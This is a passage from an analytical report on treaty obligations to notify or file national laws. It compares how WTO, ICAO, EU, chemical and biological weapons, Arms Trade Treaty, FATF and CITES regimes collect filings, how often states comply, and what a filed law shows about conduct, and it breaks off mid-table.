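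Other members cannot veto the draft. If Morland proposes a ban on lead in toy paint and Norland objects that its factories need a year to change suppliers, Morland must consider the objection but can still adopt the rule unchanged. The agreement also allows a government facing an urgent danger to act first and notify immediately afterwards, so it need not leave a toxic toy on sale for two months while waiting for comments.

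This duty is especially helpful to traders. A manufacturer that learns of a rule while it is still a draft can argue against it or start changing its product. The WTO and its partners run ePing, a free alert service that lets firms follow notices about the goods they sell. The duty is less useful for checking whether a country has an adequate law, because a government with no rule has nothing to notify, and a notice describes a proposal that may change.

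A WTO case about clove cigarettes shows the limits of enforcement. The United States banned them in 2009, and Indonesia, the main exporter, complained. In 2011 a panel found that the United States had breached Article 2.9 by failing to notify other WTO members of the proposed ban. American officials could still enforce the ban against importers while the case went on. The two governments settled in 2014, and the ban stayed in place.

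### The Chicago Convention: only the differences

The 1944 Chicago Convention governs international civil aviation. Under it, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences and runway markings. Article 38 requires a state whose rules or practices differ from a standard to notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO's Council then informs the other states. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or explain what it plans to do.

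Reporting only the differences from a shared standard can save a great deal of work. If ICAO has 1,000 standards on some subject and a state follows 990, the state needs to describe only ten differences, and a foreign airline can read those instead of searching an entire aviation code. The method works only because ICAO has written the standards in detail. If a treaty merely required "appropriate safety measures", a government would have no fixed text to compare its law with.

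The main weakness is that a state with no differences and a state that never checked both send nothing. Drafters could distinguish them by requiring each government to state that it has compared its rules with every standard, even if it found no differences. That would take more work, but a false statement would be easier to challenge than silence.

A state may also have reasons not to report a difference. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft or a pilot's licence falls short of the relevant standard, the certificate must record this, and the aircraft or pilot then needs permission to enter another state. Airlines would rather avoid having shortcomings recorded. The rule protects passengers only if governments disclose them, so a treaty that relies on self-reported differences probably needs some outside check.

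### The European Union: a standstill and unenforceable rules

Directive 2015/1535, a European Union law with earlier versions going back to 1983, covers technical rules for products and now also rules for online services. Article 5 requires member states to send drafts of such rules to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which passes them to the other member states. The Commission also translates the drafts and publishes them in an online database, where businesses can comment too.

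Under Article 6, the government must then wait three months from the day the Commission receives the draft. This standstill period becomes six months from that same day if the Commission or another member state issues a detailed opinion that a product rule would obstruct trade within the EU. It can last a year or longer if the EU is preparing its own law on the subject. There is an exception for urgent dangers, as under the WTO agreement. The government must also send the final text after adoption.

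The EU's Court of Justice gave the duty unusual force in *CIA Security* (1996). In a dispute over unfair trading, two competitors of CIA Security, a Belgian firm that sold burglar alarms, argued that its alarm lacked the approval that Belgian rules required. Belgium had never notified those rules to the Commission. The Court decided that a firm could rely on this failure in a national court, which must then refuse to apply the unnotified rules.

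In *Unilever* (2000), the Court extended this to a rule that Italy had adopted before the standstill ended. A buyer had refused to pay for olive oil because its label did not meet the rule, and the Court decided that the Italian judge should disregard the rule. Businesses therefore have a reason to check whether a government has notified its rules, so the Commission does not have to find every omission itself.

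The sanction has limits. In *Lemmens* (1998), a Dutch driver accused of drunk driving argued that the Netherlands had not notified its rules for breath-testing equipment. The Court ruled that prosecutors could still use the test result because doing so did not hinder trade in the equipment.

Most treaties could not reproduce the ruling's effect just by repeating the directive's words, because EU law takes priority over conflicting national law and individuals can often rely on it directly in their own courts. Under an ordinary treaty, many national judges would still apply a domestic statute that their government had failed to file. Making unfiled statutes unenforceable could also defeat a safety treaty's purpose. If Morland forgot to file its ban on the toxic solvent, a factory could go on making the solvent.

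### Matching the duty to its purpose

The table compares five of these duties.

| Duty | What a government sends | When | If it sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions | Translations and implementing laws | After adoption, with no deadline | A breach with no stated penalty |
| TRIPS, Article 63.2 | Laws and regulations | After they enter into force | Questions, or a dispute between governments |
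| Technical barriers to trade, Article 2.9 | A notice of the proposed rule, and the draft on request | Before adoption, with time for comment | A dispute between governments |
| Chicago Convention, Article 38 | Differences from a standard | Immediately, or within 60 days of an amendment | Others may assume that the state complies |
| EU Directive 2015/1535 | The draft, then the final text | Before adoption, followed by a standstill | National courts must refuse to apply the rule against individuals |

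If the parties mainly want to find gaps in each other's laws, they need full final texts, including the regulations, and someone with the time to read them. TRIPS comes closest because its Council can question governments about what they have filed. The Chicago method takes less work if a detailed standard already exists, but it relies on each state to find and admit its own gaps.

A government that wants to copy a good law also needs the full text, in a language its lawyers can read. A searchable public collection like WIPO Lex suits this purpose better than letters filed in a foreign ministry. Copying is risky because a statute written for a country with a large inspectorate may achieve little in a country with few inspectors. Notes on how each law works in practice would help, but a duty to send only the texts does not require governments to supply them.

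Manufacturers and governments may want reassurance that their competitors have accepted the same restrictions. Filing laws promptly after adoption is usually enough to provide it, as long as the other parties can see who has filed. The match treaty's separate letters made that difficult to see. Requiring states to file their laws when they accede, as the 1910 trafficking convention did, would give existing parties some reassurance from the start. A newcomer that has not yet passed its law could file a draft with its notice and the final text by a fixed date.

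Traders benefit most from early notice, so the WTO and EU rules on drafts suit them better than a duty to file finished laws. But early notice delays new laws and gives foreign companies a chance to lobby against strict rules. The parties to a treaty that bans a dangerous product could reduce both problems by requiring advance notice only for exemptions, and not for drafts that merely repeat the ban. Other governments could then object to a loophole before any factory depended on it.

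## Whether states send in their laws

Official filing rates range from about 40 per cent to about 96 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in what governments have to send and how officials count it. Some obligations require the text of a law, others a report describing it, and others data such as a list of subsidies. Governments can often send a statute just once, because it may stay the same for twenty years, but they have to collect data on subsidies or arms exports every year.

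Reporting rates under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned germ weapons since 1975, depend heavily on the method of counting. The convention's parties should declare certain laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and laws by 15 April each year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of a series of reports on the convention's meetings, puts the number of parties at 189. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of one of those meetings, records that 35 parties had never filed by mid-August 2025, so 154, or 81 per cent, had filed at least once. In 2024, a record year at the time, 113 parties filed, or about 60 per cent. Only 67, or 35 per cent, met the 2025 deadline.

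### Chemical weapons laws

The OPCW keeps an unusually detailed count of the states that send in their laws. Article VII(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to tell the organisation what legal and administrative measures it has taken, and in 2003 the parties' conference also asked for the full texts. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 184 of the 193 parties had sent some information by 31 July 2025, and 159 had sent the text of at least some of their measures.

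A party can send a text that leaves out much of what the convention requires. The OPCW's staff look for seven elements, including a ban on the weapons, penalties, controls on chemicals, and criminal law that also covers acts abroad. In 2025, 130 parties had all seven and 36 had some of them. The remaining 27 had no implementing law or had not reported one. A year earlier, the counts were 128, 36 and 29 (OPCW, 2024). If two parties completed their laws each year, the 63 without all seven elements would need more than thirty years.

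These figures rely on governments' own reports, some of which are old. The OPCW asks every party for an update each year, and 136 replied in 2025. For the others, it generally kept the previous entry. That year, only one party, Sao Tome and Principe, sent legal texts for the first time, and 11 others added to their earlier filings.

New filings matter because the convention changes, and a statute on file since 2005 may no longer show whether a country bans everything it has promised to ban. In June 2020, additions to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals took effect for every party. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the new list applied in the domestic law of 82 parties, and 12 more were working on it. The other 99 had not changed their laws or had not told the organisation.

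### Laws that nobody can count in advance

The OPCW can calculate a filing rate because every party owes it at least some information. It is harder to measure whether WTO members meet their duty to notify intellectual property laws. CAREC's *WTO Notification Requirements*, a training presentation from a Central Asian cooperation programme, describes these notifications as one-time or ad hoc, and treats timeliness, quality and completeness as separate questions from whether a member has filed. If a member has sent nothing for five years, it may have neglected its duty, or its laws may not have changed. The WTO would have to find every amendment itself before it could calculate the percentage that members have filed.

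Some WTO duties have a fixed due date, so officials can list who is late. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which aims to simplify customs procedures, members must notify the WTO of, among other things, where they publish their import rules and what rules they apply to customs brokers. The WTO's *Secretariat Outreach Work on Overdue Transparency Notifications and Broken Links* (2025) reports that between 13 and 18 members were overdue on each of four such duties in November 2025. A web address is easier to send than a customs code, but it can stop working, and the secretariat was also following up on broken links.

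The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since 15 September 2025, gives members a year to describe their fisheries regimes and refer to the relevant laws. Twelve members had sent initial notifications by the first meeting of its committee, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Fisheries Subsidy Panel Holds First Meet*. That is few for an agreement that needed more than 100 members to take effect, but members still had time to file.

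Compliance is also hard to count in civil aviation. The 193 states bound by the Chicago Convention have to notify ICAO only of differences from its standards, so the number that have filed does not show how many have met this duty. ICAO has partly addressed this with an online checklist where governments can record "no difference" against a standard. Its auditors also check whether a government has a procedure for finding and notifying differences, which is more informative than the number of differences it has filed.

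### Reports about laws

In April 2004, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. It called on governments to report within six months on what they had done or planned to do. By November 2025, 21 years after that deadline, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported, according to the 1540 Committee (2025), which the Council set up to monitor the resolution.

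The age of many reports matters more than the eight that are missing. The 1540 Committee has received 539 reports from 185 states. Of these, 354 are updates to a state's first report, which is fewer than two per state over two decades. The Council encourages updates but does not require them, and in one recent year only two states sent additional information. The committee's chair and experts met several of the eight non-reporting governments that year, but the number of reporting states stayed at 185.

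The committee also offers practical help. According to UNODA's *1540er* (2026), the committee took part in 26 outreach events between August 2025 and March 2026 and published a reference guide on export controls. The Council will review the resolution in 2027.

The Arms Trade Treaty sets a clearer deadline for states that join late. Each party must report its implementing measures, including its laws, within a year of the treaty's entry into force for that party. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by the treaty's secretariat, shows that 94 of the 116 parties required to report had done so as of August 2026. That is 81 per cent, although the slides give 85. Parties should also report new measures when appropriate, but the secretariat had received only eight updates in more than ten years.

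The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) records that the parties added a form on legislation, Form E, to the biological weapons declarations in 1991. Governments use it to state which kinds of law they have and whether these have changed. They should be ready to supply the texts, but other states have to ask for them, so a completed form shows only what laws a government says it has.

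A government new to the system can start with Form E, which covers laws, and add the other forms in later years. BWPP (2023), a monitoring project run by non-governmental organisations, gives this as an example of the step-by-step approach that some parties recommend. Starting with laws is sensible because a justice ministry can usually list them without surveying every laboratory in the country.

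It is less clear when a new party should start submitting declarations. At the August 2025 meeting, Germany asked whether a state that had just acceded owed a declaration for the previous year or for the year it joined. The head of the support unit could not give a precise answer, saying it depended partly on the state. The Arms Trade Treaty avoids this uncertainty by counting from the date it enters into force for each party.

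### Data on subsidies, arms and chemicals

The WTO requires its members to notify their subsidies so that others can see which industries each government supports. In practice, full notifications are due every two years. At the end of April 2026, ten months after the latest deadline, 100 members had not sent theirs, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). This means that about 66 of the 166 members, or 40 per cent, had done so.

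Some members file eventually. Williams (2016), in *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies*, reported that 89 of the WTO's 164 members had still not submitted their 2015 notification 16 months after it was due, which means about 46 per cent had filed. The 2013 notification was more than three years late by then, and 63 members had still not submitted it, which means about 62 per cent had filed.

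Arms Trade Treaty parties must also report their arms exports and imports every year by 31 May. By late August 2026, 61 per cent of the 115 parties that owed a report on 2025 had sent one. The figure for reports on laws is 81 per cent, but parties had more than a decade to send those and only a few months to send their 2025 data. The Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute, notes that parties may leave commercially sensitive or national security information out of their annual reports, so a report sent on time can still be incomplete.

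The Chemical Weapons Convention requires annual declarations from parties with certain chemical plants. According to OPCW (2026), 66 parties with activities to declare filed their declarations for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, as did six with nothing to declare. Most countries have no such plants, so dividing these 72 filings by the convention's 193 parties would give a misleading filing rate.

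### What earlier studies found

States have long reported poorly under treaties. In *International Agreements Are Not Well Monitored* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which examined government programmes for Congress, reviewed eight environmental agreements. It found that many parties reported late, incompletely or not at all. Developing countries often lacked the resources to collect the information, and the agreements' secretariats had little money or authority to check the reports they received.

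Reporting under the Montreal Protocol was once criticised but has since improved greatly. Nearly every party now sends its annual data on ozone-damaging chemicals. The protocol's fund pays for small government offices that collect the data in developing countries. Under rules adopted in 1994, a developing country could also lose its easier timetable for cutting the chemicals if it failed to report its baseline figures. The parties introduced the funding and the penalty at about the same time, so it is unclear how much either would have achieved alone.

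MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires parties to send the International Maritime Organization (IMO) the texts of their laws and annual reports on the penalties they impose. Ronald Mitchell found in *Intentional Oil Pollution at Sea* (1994) that many parties did not send the reports on penalties. Yet European port authorities regularly entered the results of their ship inspections in a shared database under a 1982 agreement, the Paris Memorandum.

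Port authorities had a practical reason to share their inspection results. An inspector in Rotterdam could look up whether a tanker had recently passed inspection in Hamburg and, if it had, spend the day on another ship. Those who wrote reports to the IMO got no comparable benefit. The IMO's audits of its member states have been compulsory since 2016 and cover whether a government communicates its laws and other required information, so omissions are now more likely to be found.

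In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons assembled the reporting record of parties to the Convention against Torture, whose committee of experts reads each government's report and questions its officials in public. They recorded whether governments submitted reports and scored each report on its quality and on how well it addressed what the committee wanted to know. A long report that described a country's constitution but left out its prisons would have counted as submitted but scored poorly.

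Governments were more likely to submit reports if their neighbours did, if they were more committed to human rights, and if they had stronger institutions. More democratic governments, particularly new democracies, tended to write better reports. In a later article, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Creamer and Simmons found that taking part in the process was associated with less torture. They argued that reports gave local campaigners, journalists and legislators information they could use to press for change. Torture reports attract much more public attention than customs notifications, so other filing duties may not have the same effect.

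### Lack of staff

Governments often say they lack the people to prepare filings. At a workshop on the convention in late 2024, UN staff surveyed about 60 officials responsible for the biological weapons declarations. Of these, 42 per cent had done the work for only one or two years, and 33 per cent spent more than two weeks on each declaration. Almost half wanted guidance or significant help. Because these officials attended the workshop, their governments were probably more engaged than most.

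More staff would not always solve the problem, because many of the officials who prepare the declarations have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. The OPCW similarly says that some of its parties have no overview of their own laws on chemical weapons, and that a few reported fewer legal measures in 2025 than before. It partly attributes this to poor record-keeping. A government can have a law and fail to file it because the official who knew about it has changed jobs.

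Training seems to have helped. Since 2022, the UN's biological weapons staff have held 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 parties and one state outside the treaty. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, and nine countries filed for the first time in 2025. On-time declarations rose from 39 to 67 over the same five years.

Some of that increase must have other causes. According to CBW Events, the number of declarations has risen since a small dip in 2017, five years before this training began. The 2020 deadline also fell early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when health ministries were unusually busy, so the starting figure may have been low. The head of the support unit credited both the outreach and greater interest among governments. He warned that the gains could disappear if the donations that pay for the work stopped.

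Some missing filings would take hardly any work. According to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at goods council meeting*, the United States complained at the WTO that some members had not sent required notifications for decades, although many needed only to say that they had nothing to report. It also complained that written questions had gone unanswered for years. Another member replied that the United States and the European Union, which both have plenty of trade officials, had also left questions unanswered.

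### Unclear or difficult forms

Better forms may save time, but the biological weapons declarations suggest that the forms are not the main obstacle to participation. The parties last changed them substantially in 1991 and made minor changes in 2011. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports that participation first passed half of the parties in 2021. Most of the recent increase therefore happened while the forms stayed the same.

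Reminders and electronic filing had modest effects at first. In 2006, the parties asked the support unit to create an electronic version of the forms and remind governments three months before each deadline, and asked every government to name a contact person. Five years later, their review conference noted only a small increase in participation. A much improved online platform opened in March 2024, but governments used it for 30 of the first 102 declarations in 2025 and sent most of the rest by email.

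The OPCW introduced its own platform for updates on national laws in 2020. The table shows how many parties replied to its yearly request.

| Year | Replies |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 53 |
| 2016 | 89 |
| 2018 | 130 |
| 2019 | 127 |
| 2020 | 104 |
| 2022 | 105 |
| 2023 | 128 |
| 2024 | 140 |
| 2025 | 136 |

Most of the increase in replies came before the platform opened. They then fell during the pandemic and recovered as the OPCW sent more reminders and followed up with individual governments. The platform has been more useful for improving accuracy, because officials can compare a new answer with the previous year's and ask about any contradiction.

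The WTO secretariat emailed each member that was late with its trade facilitation notifications, sending the relevant articles, the due dates, a template and examples from other members, and offering further help. Ten members responded with 12 notifications. These made up between 16 and 20 per cent of the backlog, depending on whether the 61 notifications still listed as overdue already excluded them. That is a good result for a few emails, but most late filers did not respond, so they probably needed more than a template.

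### Little reward for filing

Few officials read the filings that others work hard to prepare. In the 2024 survey, only 7 per cent of the officials regularly read other countries' biological weapons declarations, while 29 per cent never looked at them and another 30 per cent hardly ever did. An official who knows this may reasonably spend less time on their own country's declaration than on a task that a minister wants done quickly.

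Mitchell's inspectors had the opposite experience, since they used each other's entries in their daily work. The OPCW likewise relies on chemical weapons declarations to decide which plants to inspect. In the same survey, 77 per cent of the officials thought a collective discussion of the biological weapons declarations would be valuable. Switzerland has suggested that the UN compile facts and trends from these declarations instead of only counting how many arrive.

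Preparing a filing can also be useful to the government that sends it. An official listing every law on dangerous pathogens may discover that the health and agriculture ministries each thought the other was responsible for one of them. But governments usually see this benefit only after starting the work, so it does little to persuade those that have never filed.

### Unwillingness

Some governments would rather not disclose what they are doing, though this is probably a bigger reason for not reporting subsidies than for not sending in laws. A published statute is usually available to anyone, while details of a subsidy can help a foreign government prepare a complaint. Members are legally bound to notify their subsidies, but ten months after the latest deadline only about 40 per cent had done so.

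By contrast, Shearer and colleagues found disagreement over whether the biological weapons declarations are obligatory. Review conferences have "urged" or "called upon" parties to send them, and about 60 per cent did so in 2024. Several speakers in August 2025 wanted to make them mandatory, according to CBW Events (2025). A binding duty would settle whether parties must send declarations but, judging by the subsidy figures, might not bring in many more.

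The pattern for laws is harder to interpret. Only nine of the 27 parties without a reported chemical weapons law answered the OPCW's 2025 request, compared with 127 of the 166 that had one. Those that did not answer may have been embarrassed, or their ministries may have been too weak to draft a law or answer letters. But 25 of the 27 had at some point told the OPCW about a draft, so most were not trying to hide that they had no law.

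Confidentiality can make filing easier for a cautious government. About 65 per cent of the biological weapons declarations in 2025 were open only to other parties, as were 23 of the 94 Arms Trade Treaty reports on implementing measures. But Shearer and colleagues found that restricted access, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis had made the biological weapons declarations less useful. Governments have less reason to keep their laws confidential, since most already publish them at home.

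### Public lists and penalties

Publicly naming states that file late does not reliably get them to file. WTO officials publish records of which members have notified their subsidies, and committee chairs have complained about the gaps for years. The 2016 and 2026 counts show no sign of lasting improvement, though they do not prove that reporting got worse, because they were taken at different intervals after their deadlines.

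The OPCW's annual reports also name the parties that lack laws, and its results are better. *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025) reports that in October 2003, when the parties agreed on an action plan, about 60 per cent had sent information under Article VII(5) and about a third said they had laws covering all the key areas. By July 2025, those shares were 95 and 67 per cent. The OPCW changed its criteria for a complete law in 2013, so the 2025 figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. The OPCW also combined public reporting with legal advice, model examples and repeated contact with individual governments, whereas the WTO's committee on subsidies mainly asked members to comply.

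The European Union's penalty had a more dramatic effect in at least one country. After the *CIA Security* ruling of 1996 made unnotified technical rules unenforceable, Dutch ministries searched their rules for any they had failed to notify. In 1997, they disclosed that they had found several hundred, and the government began sending them to Brussels. The episode is known in the Netherlands as the Securitel affair. The ministries had enough staff to find the rules once they had a reason to look. Nobody knew how many unnotified rules remained elsewhere in the EU, so the episode does not give a filing rate before and after the ruling.

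Penalties for late filing are hard to agree on when many of the states that would have to approve them file late themselves. In 2018, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others proposed sanctions for WTO members that repeatedly failed to file. Developing countries objected that this would punish governments for lacking staff. Penalizing late filers only after they have refused an offer of help would answer much of that objection.

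### The regimes compared

The first four rows cover legal texts and notices about them, the next four cover reports describing laws or other measures, and the last three cover data. "Ever" means that a government counts as having filed even if its only filing is many years old.

| Regime and duty | Number bound | Number filing | Date and type of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: text of laws | 193 | 159 (82%) | July 2025, ever |
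| WTO: intellectual property laws | 166 | No rate, because the number of laws due is unknown | – |
| WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement: notices about customs rules and contacts | Members whose due date has passed | All but 13 to 18 for each duty | November 2025, ever |
| Chicago Convention: differences from standards | 193 | No rate, because a state may have no differences | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: information on measures | 193 | 184 (95%); 136 (70%) answered the latest request | July 2025, ever; 2025 request |
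| Resolution 1540: first report | 193 | 185 (96%) | November 2025, ever |
| Arms Trade Treaty: report on implementing measures | 116 | 94 (81%) | August 2026, ever |
| Biological Weapons Convention: yearly declaration, including Form E on laws | 189 | 113 (about 60%); 67 (35%) on time | 2024, whole year; April 2025 deadline |
| WTO: subsidies | 166 | About 66 (40%) | April 2026, ten months after the deadline |
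| Arms Trade Treaty: arms exports and imports | 115 | About 70 (61%) | August 2026, three months after the deadline |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: declarations of past activities | Parties with relevant plants or chemicals | 72, including six with nothing to declare | March 2026, on time |

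## What a filed law shows about conduct

The 130 parties that have reported complete chemical weapons laws have given other governments only indirect evidence that they keep the ban on those weapons. The strength of that evidence depends on who is likely to break the ban.

### From a filed text to compliance

Inferring a state's conduct from the law it has filed assumes that the text is complete and in force, that officials apply it, and that it binds the state as well as private persons.

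Other governments can check whether a filed law is complete by reading it, if they know what else to ask for. According to a status table from CITES (2025), the convention on trade in endangered species, Antigua and Barbuda passed a wildlife trade law in 2019 but by February 2025 had still not finished the regulations needed to apply it. Belize only had to officially appoint a scientific authority to advise on permits to complete its legislation.

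A complete law may not be in force. Britain's Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, is still on the statute book, but no government has brought it into effect. A foreign official who had only the text could not tell whether the Act was in force.

It is harder to see from abroad whether officials apply a law. In the imaginary state of Morland, the Solvents Act would not look weak on paper even if there were two inspectors for 400 factories, or if the fine were smaller than a day's profit from the banned solvent.

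A law may also not apply to the state itself. Some statutes exempt the armed forces, and in Britain a statute binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. Even without an exemption, a prosecutor enforcing the law would have to bring a case against the government that employs them.

Small doubts about each of the four assumptions add up. If each assumption holds for 90 per cent of the filings that met the earlier ones, all four hold for 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of filings. At 70 per cent each, all four hold for 24 per cent. These figures are invented, because few organisations measure what happens after a government passes a law.

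### Separate grades for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body with 40 members, does measure this. It sets standards against money laundering (disguising the profits of crime as lawful income) and the financing of terrorism. The standards are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through nine regional bodies that use the same assessment method.

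FATF's 40 recommendations set out the laws and institutions a country should have, such as a law against money laundering and a requirement that banks identify their customers. The 11 "immediate outcomes" describe what the system should achieve in practice, such as supervisors who make banks follow the rules.

A team of experts from several governments assesses each country's laws and their results. It compares the country's laws and regulations with each recommendation and gives one of four grades, from non-compliant to compliant. It also visits the country, where officials have to demonstrate results, and grades effectiveness on each outcome from low to high. A country that requires banks to identify their customers could get a good grade for its law and a poor one for results if the banks rarely do it.

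FATF (2022) combined the grades of the 120 countries and territories assessed between 2013 and the end of 2021. The table shows the average share of grades that fell in the top two of the four levels.

| Group or subject | Laws | Results |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| Rules on who really owns companies, all 120 | 52% | 9% |

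The last row concerns anonymous companies, which criminals often use to hide money. About half of the countries had adequate rules requiring companies to disclose their real owners, but fewer than one in ten could show that the rules worked well. Only 10 per cent of countries got a good grade for the results of their supervision.

### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from the way FATF compiled the figures. After an assessment, a country can pass better laws and ask for higher legal grades. FATF used these updated grades in its 2022 report where it could, but the grades for results still dated from the original assessments.

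The effect is visible in the first recommendation, which requires countries to assess their risks and focus on the greatest ones. Among countries that belong only to regional bodies, 42 per cent had a good legal grade at the original assessment and 70 per cent had one after later updates, but only 19 per cent had a good grade for the related outcome. The gap was therefore 23 percentage points when the assessors visited and 51 points after the updates. More than half of the later gap came from new laws whose results nobody had yet graded.

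At the original assessment, about 76 per cent of FATF members had a good legal grade in this area, while 83 per cent had a good grade for the outcome. The comparison is rough because the outcome also depends on other recommendations, but it shows that a weak legal grade doesn't always mean weak practice.

A poor grade for results also does not prove that a government is ignoring its own law. The outcomes cover how well a country deals with crime, and a diligent police force can fail to trace money through five foreign companies. A country with poor records may struggle to show what it has achieved. The results of a ban on making a product would be easier to judge, because they depend on whether factories have stopped making it.

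Even so, much of the gap is probably real. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed a risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, which left officials little time to act on it. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. Their statutes alone would have made their systems look much stronger than they were.

FATF therefore checks practice before it removes a country from its "grey list", the public list of countries under closer monitoring. In June 2026, FATF decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed its reforms, but it still wanted a visit to verify that officials had begun to carry them out and would continue. Bolivia had more left to do, and in *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) FATF called on it to punish breaches of its company ownership rules and to investigate more money laundering.

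There are no newer averages comparable to those from 2022. The first two FATF reports from a new round of assessments appeared in December 2025. FATF adopted three more in February 2026, on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF 2026), and reports on Canada and Türkiye followed in June. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026) lists the new grades separately because assessors now use a revised method and revised standards. An average of so few countries would also be a poor guide to the other 200.

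### How CITES classifies wildlife laws

CITES requires permits for international trade in more than 40,900 species of animals and plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna* (2026). Each party needs a law that customs officers can use, because without one they may have no power to seize a crate of parrots. CITES officials have been reviewing these laws since 1992 under the National Legislation Project. CITES's *National laws for implementation of the Convention* (2016) describes the project's origin.

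The reviewers ask whether a country's law does four things:

- names the authorities that issue permits and give scientific advice
- bans trade that breaches the convention
- penalises that trade
- allows officials to confiscate the specimens

A law in Category 1 generally meets all four requirements, one in Category 2 meets between one and three, and one in Category 3 meets none. A state that accedes has eight years before the secretariat puts its law in a category. CITES's *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025) gives the position in December 2024:

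| Category | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 47 | 25.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 10.8% |
| Not yet classified (Turkmenistan) | 1 | 0.5% |

Uganda's move to Category 1 in February 2025 raised that category's total to 118. At the parties' conference late that year, the United States proposed text noting that about a third of parties still lacked appropriate measures, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). Many of those parties had belonged to the convention for decades.

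### The threat of suspended trade

If a party fails to pass an adequate law, a committee of the parties can recommend that all other parties suspend commercial trade with it in the listed species. The recommendation takes effect after 60 days unless the party adopts the law or takes substantial steps towards doing so. In November 2023, the committee made such recommendations against six parties.

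| Party | Did the suspension take effect? | Its law by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | No | Adopted, in Category 1 |
| Congo | No | Final draft, with adoption planned for early 2025 |
| Comoros | No | Draft sent in January 2024, then no further news |
| Oman | Yes | Adopted in October 2024, with regulations still in draft |
| Dominica | Yes | Draft sent in February 2024, which showed no progress |
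| Libya | Yes | No news since May 2022 |

The threat seems to have helped in Sierra Leone, Congo and Oman. Oman sent the same update in 2023 as in 2020, but passed a law within a year of the committee's decision. The secretariat had also given Oman more advice than it gave any other party, so the suspension may not be the only reason Oman passed the law.

Some governments do just enough to avoid a suspension. Mongolia avoided one in 2022 and another in 2023 by reporting progress shortly before each would have taken effect. It then stopped reporting, and CITES officials concluded that its reports had seemed aimed only at avoiding suspension. Djibouti and Somalia, by contrast, have been under suspension since 2004 and still had no adequate law in early 2025, perhaps because they had too little legal wildlife trade to lose.

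The categories also measure only what is in the law. Mexico is in Category 1, but it has a separate compliance plan because of illegal fishing for the totoaba, a large protected fish whose swim bladder sells for high prices in China. In 2025, the parties urged Mexico to complete the plan, and Mexico reported more inspections and heavier penalties. The parties also invited governments that already had laws to look for loopholes in them, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records.

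### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Money launderers and wildlife smugglers are mostly private criminals, and governments at least claim to want to stop them. A filed law is much weaker evidence of conduct when the government itself wants to do what the treaty forbids.

The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, signed the treaty in April 1972 and ratified it in March 1975. Between those dates, its leaders created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to work on vaccines and medicines but secretly developed weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the programme expanded after the country accepted the ban. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

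Article IV of the convention requires each party to take the measures needed to ban these weapons on its territory, but it doesn't require the party to send its laws to anyone. Even if it did, the Soviet government could have passed a strict ban with long prison sentences and filed an accurate translation on time without revealing anything about Biopreparat. The orders that created the organisation were secret, and much of the equipment for growing bacteria can be used in a vaccine plant as well as a weapons plant. No Soviet prosecutor would have charged officials for carrying out the leadership's orders.

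The United States, by contrast, renounced biological weapons in 1969 but did not make them a specific crime until 1990. If both governments had filed their laws in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union had written the strict ban just described, the Soviet filing would have looked better even though the Soviet Union had the secret programme.

The evidence against the Soviet Union came from elsewhere. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme.

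American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw signs of weapons work, which their hosts denied, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The visits revealed more than any statute could have, but the experts knew where to go and what to look for largely because of information from Pasechnik. Inspectors without it might have accepted the explanation about vaccines.

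### What filings are still good for

The other parties can learn more about a party's compliance from a missing or inadequate law than from an adequate one. Suppose that 70 of a treaty's 100 parties comply with it, and that 60 of those 70 have filed an adequate law, as have 15 of the 30 that do not comply. The compliance rate is then 80% among parties that have filed an adequate law and 40% among the rest, compared with 70% overall.

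| | Comply | Do not comply | Share that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
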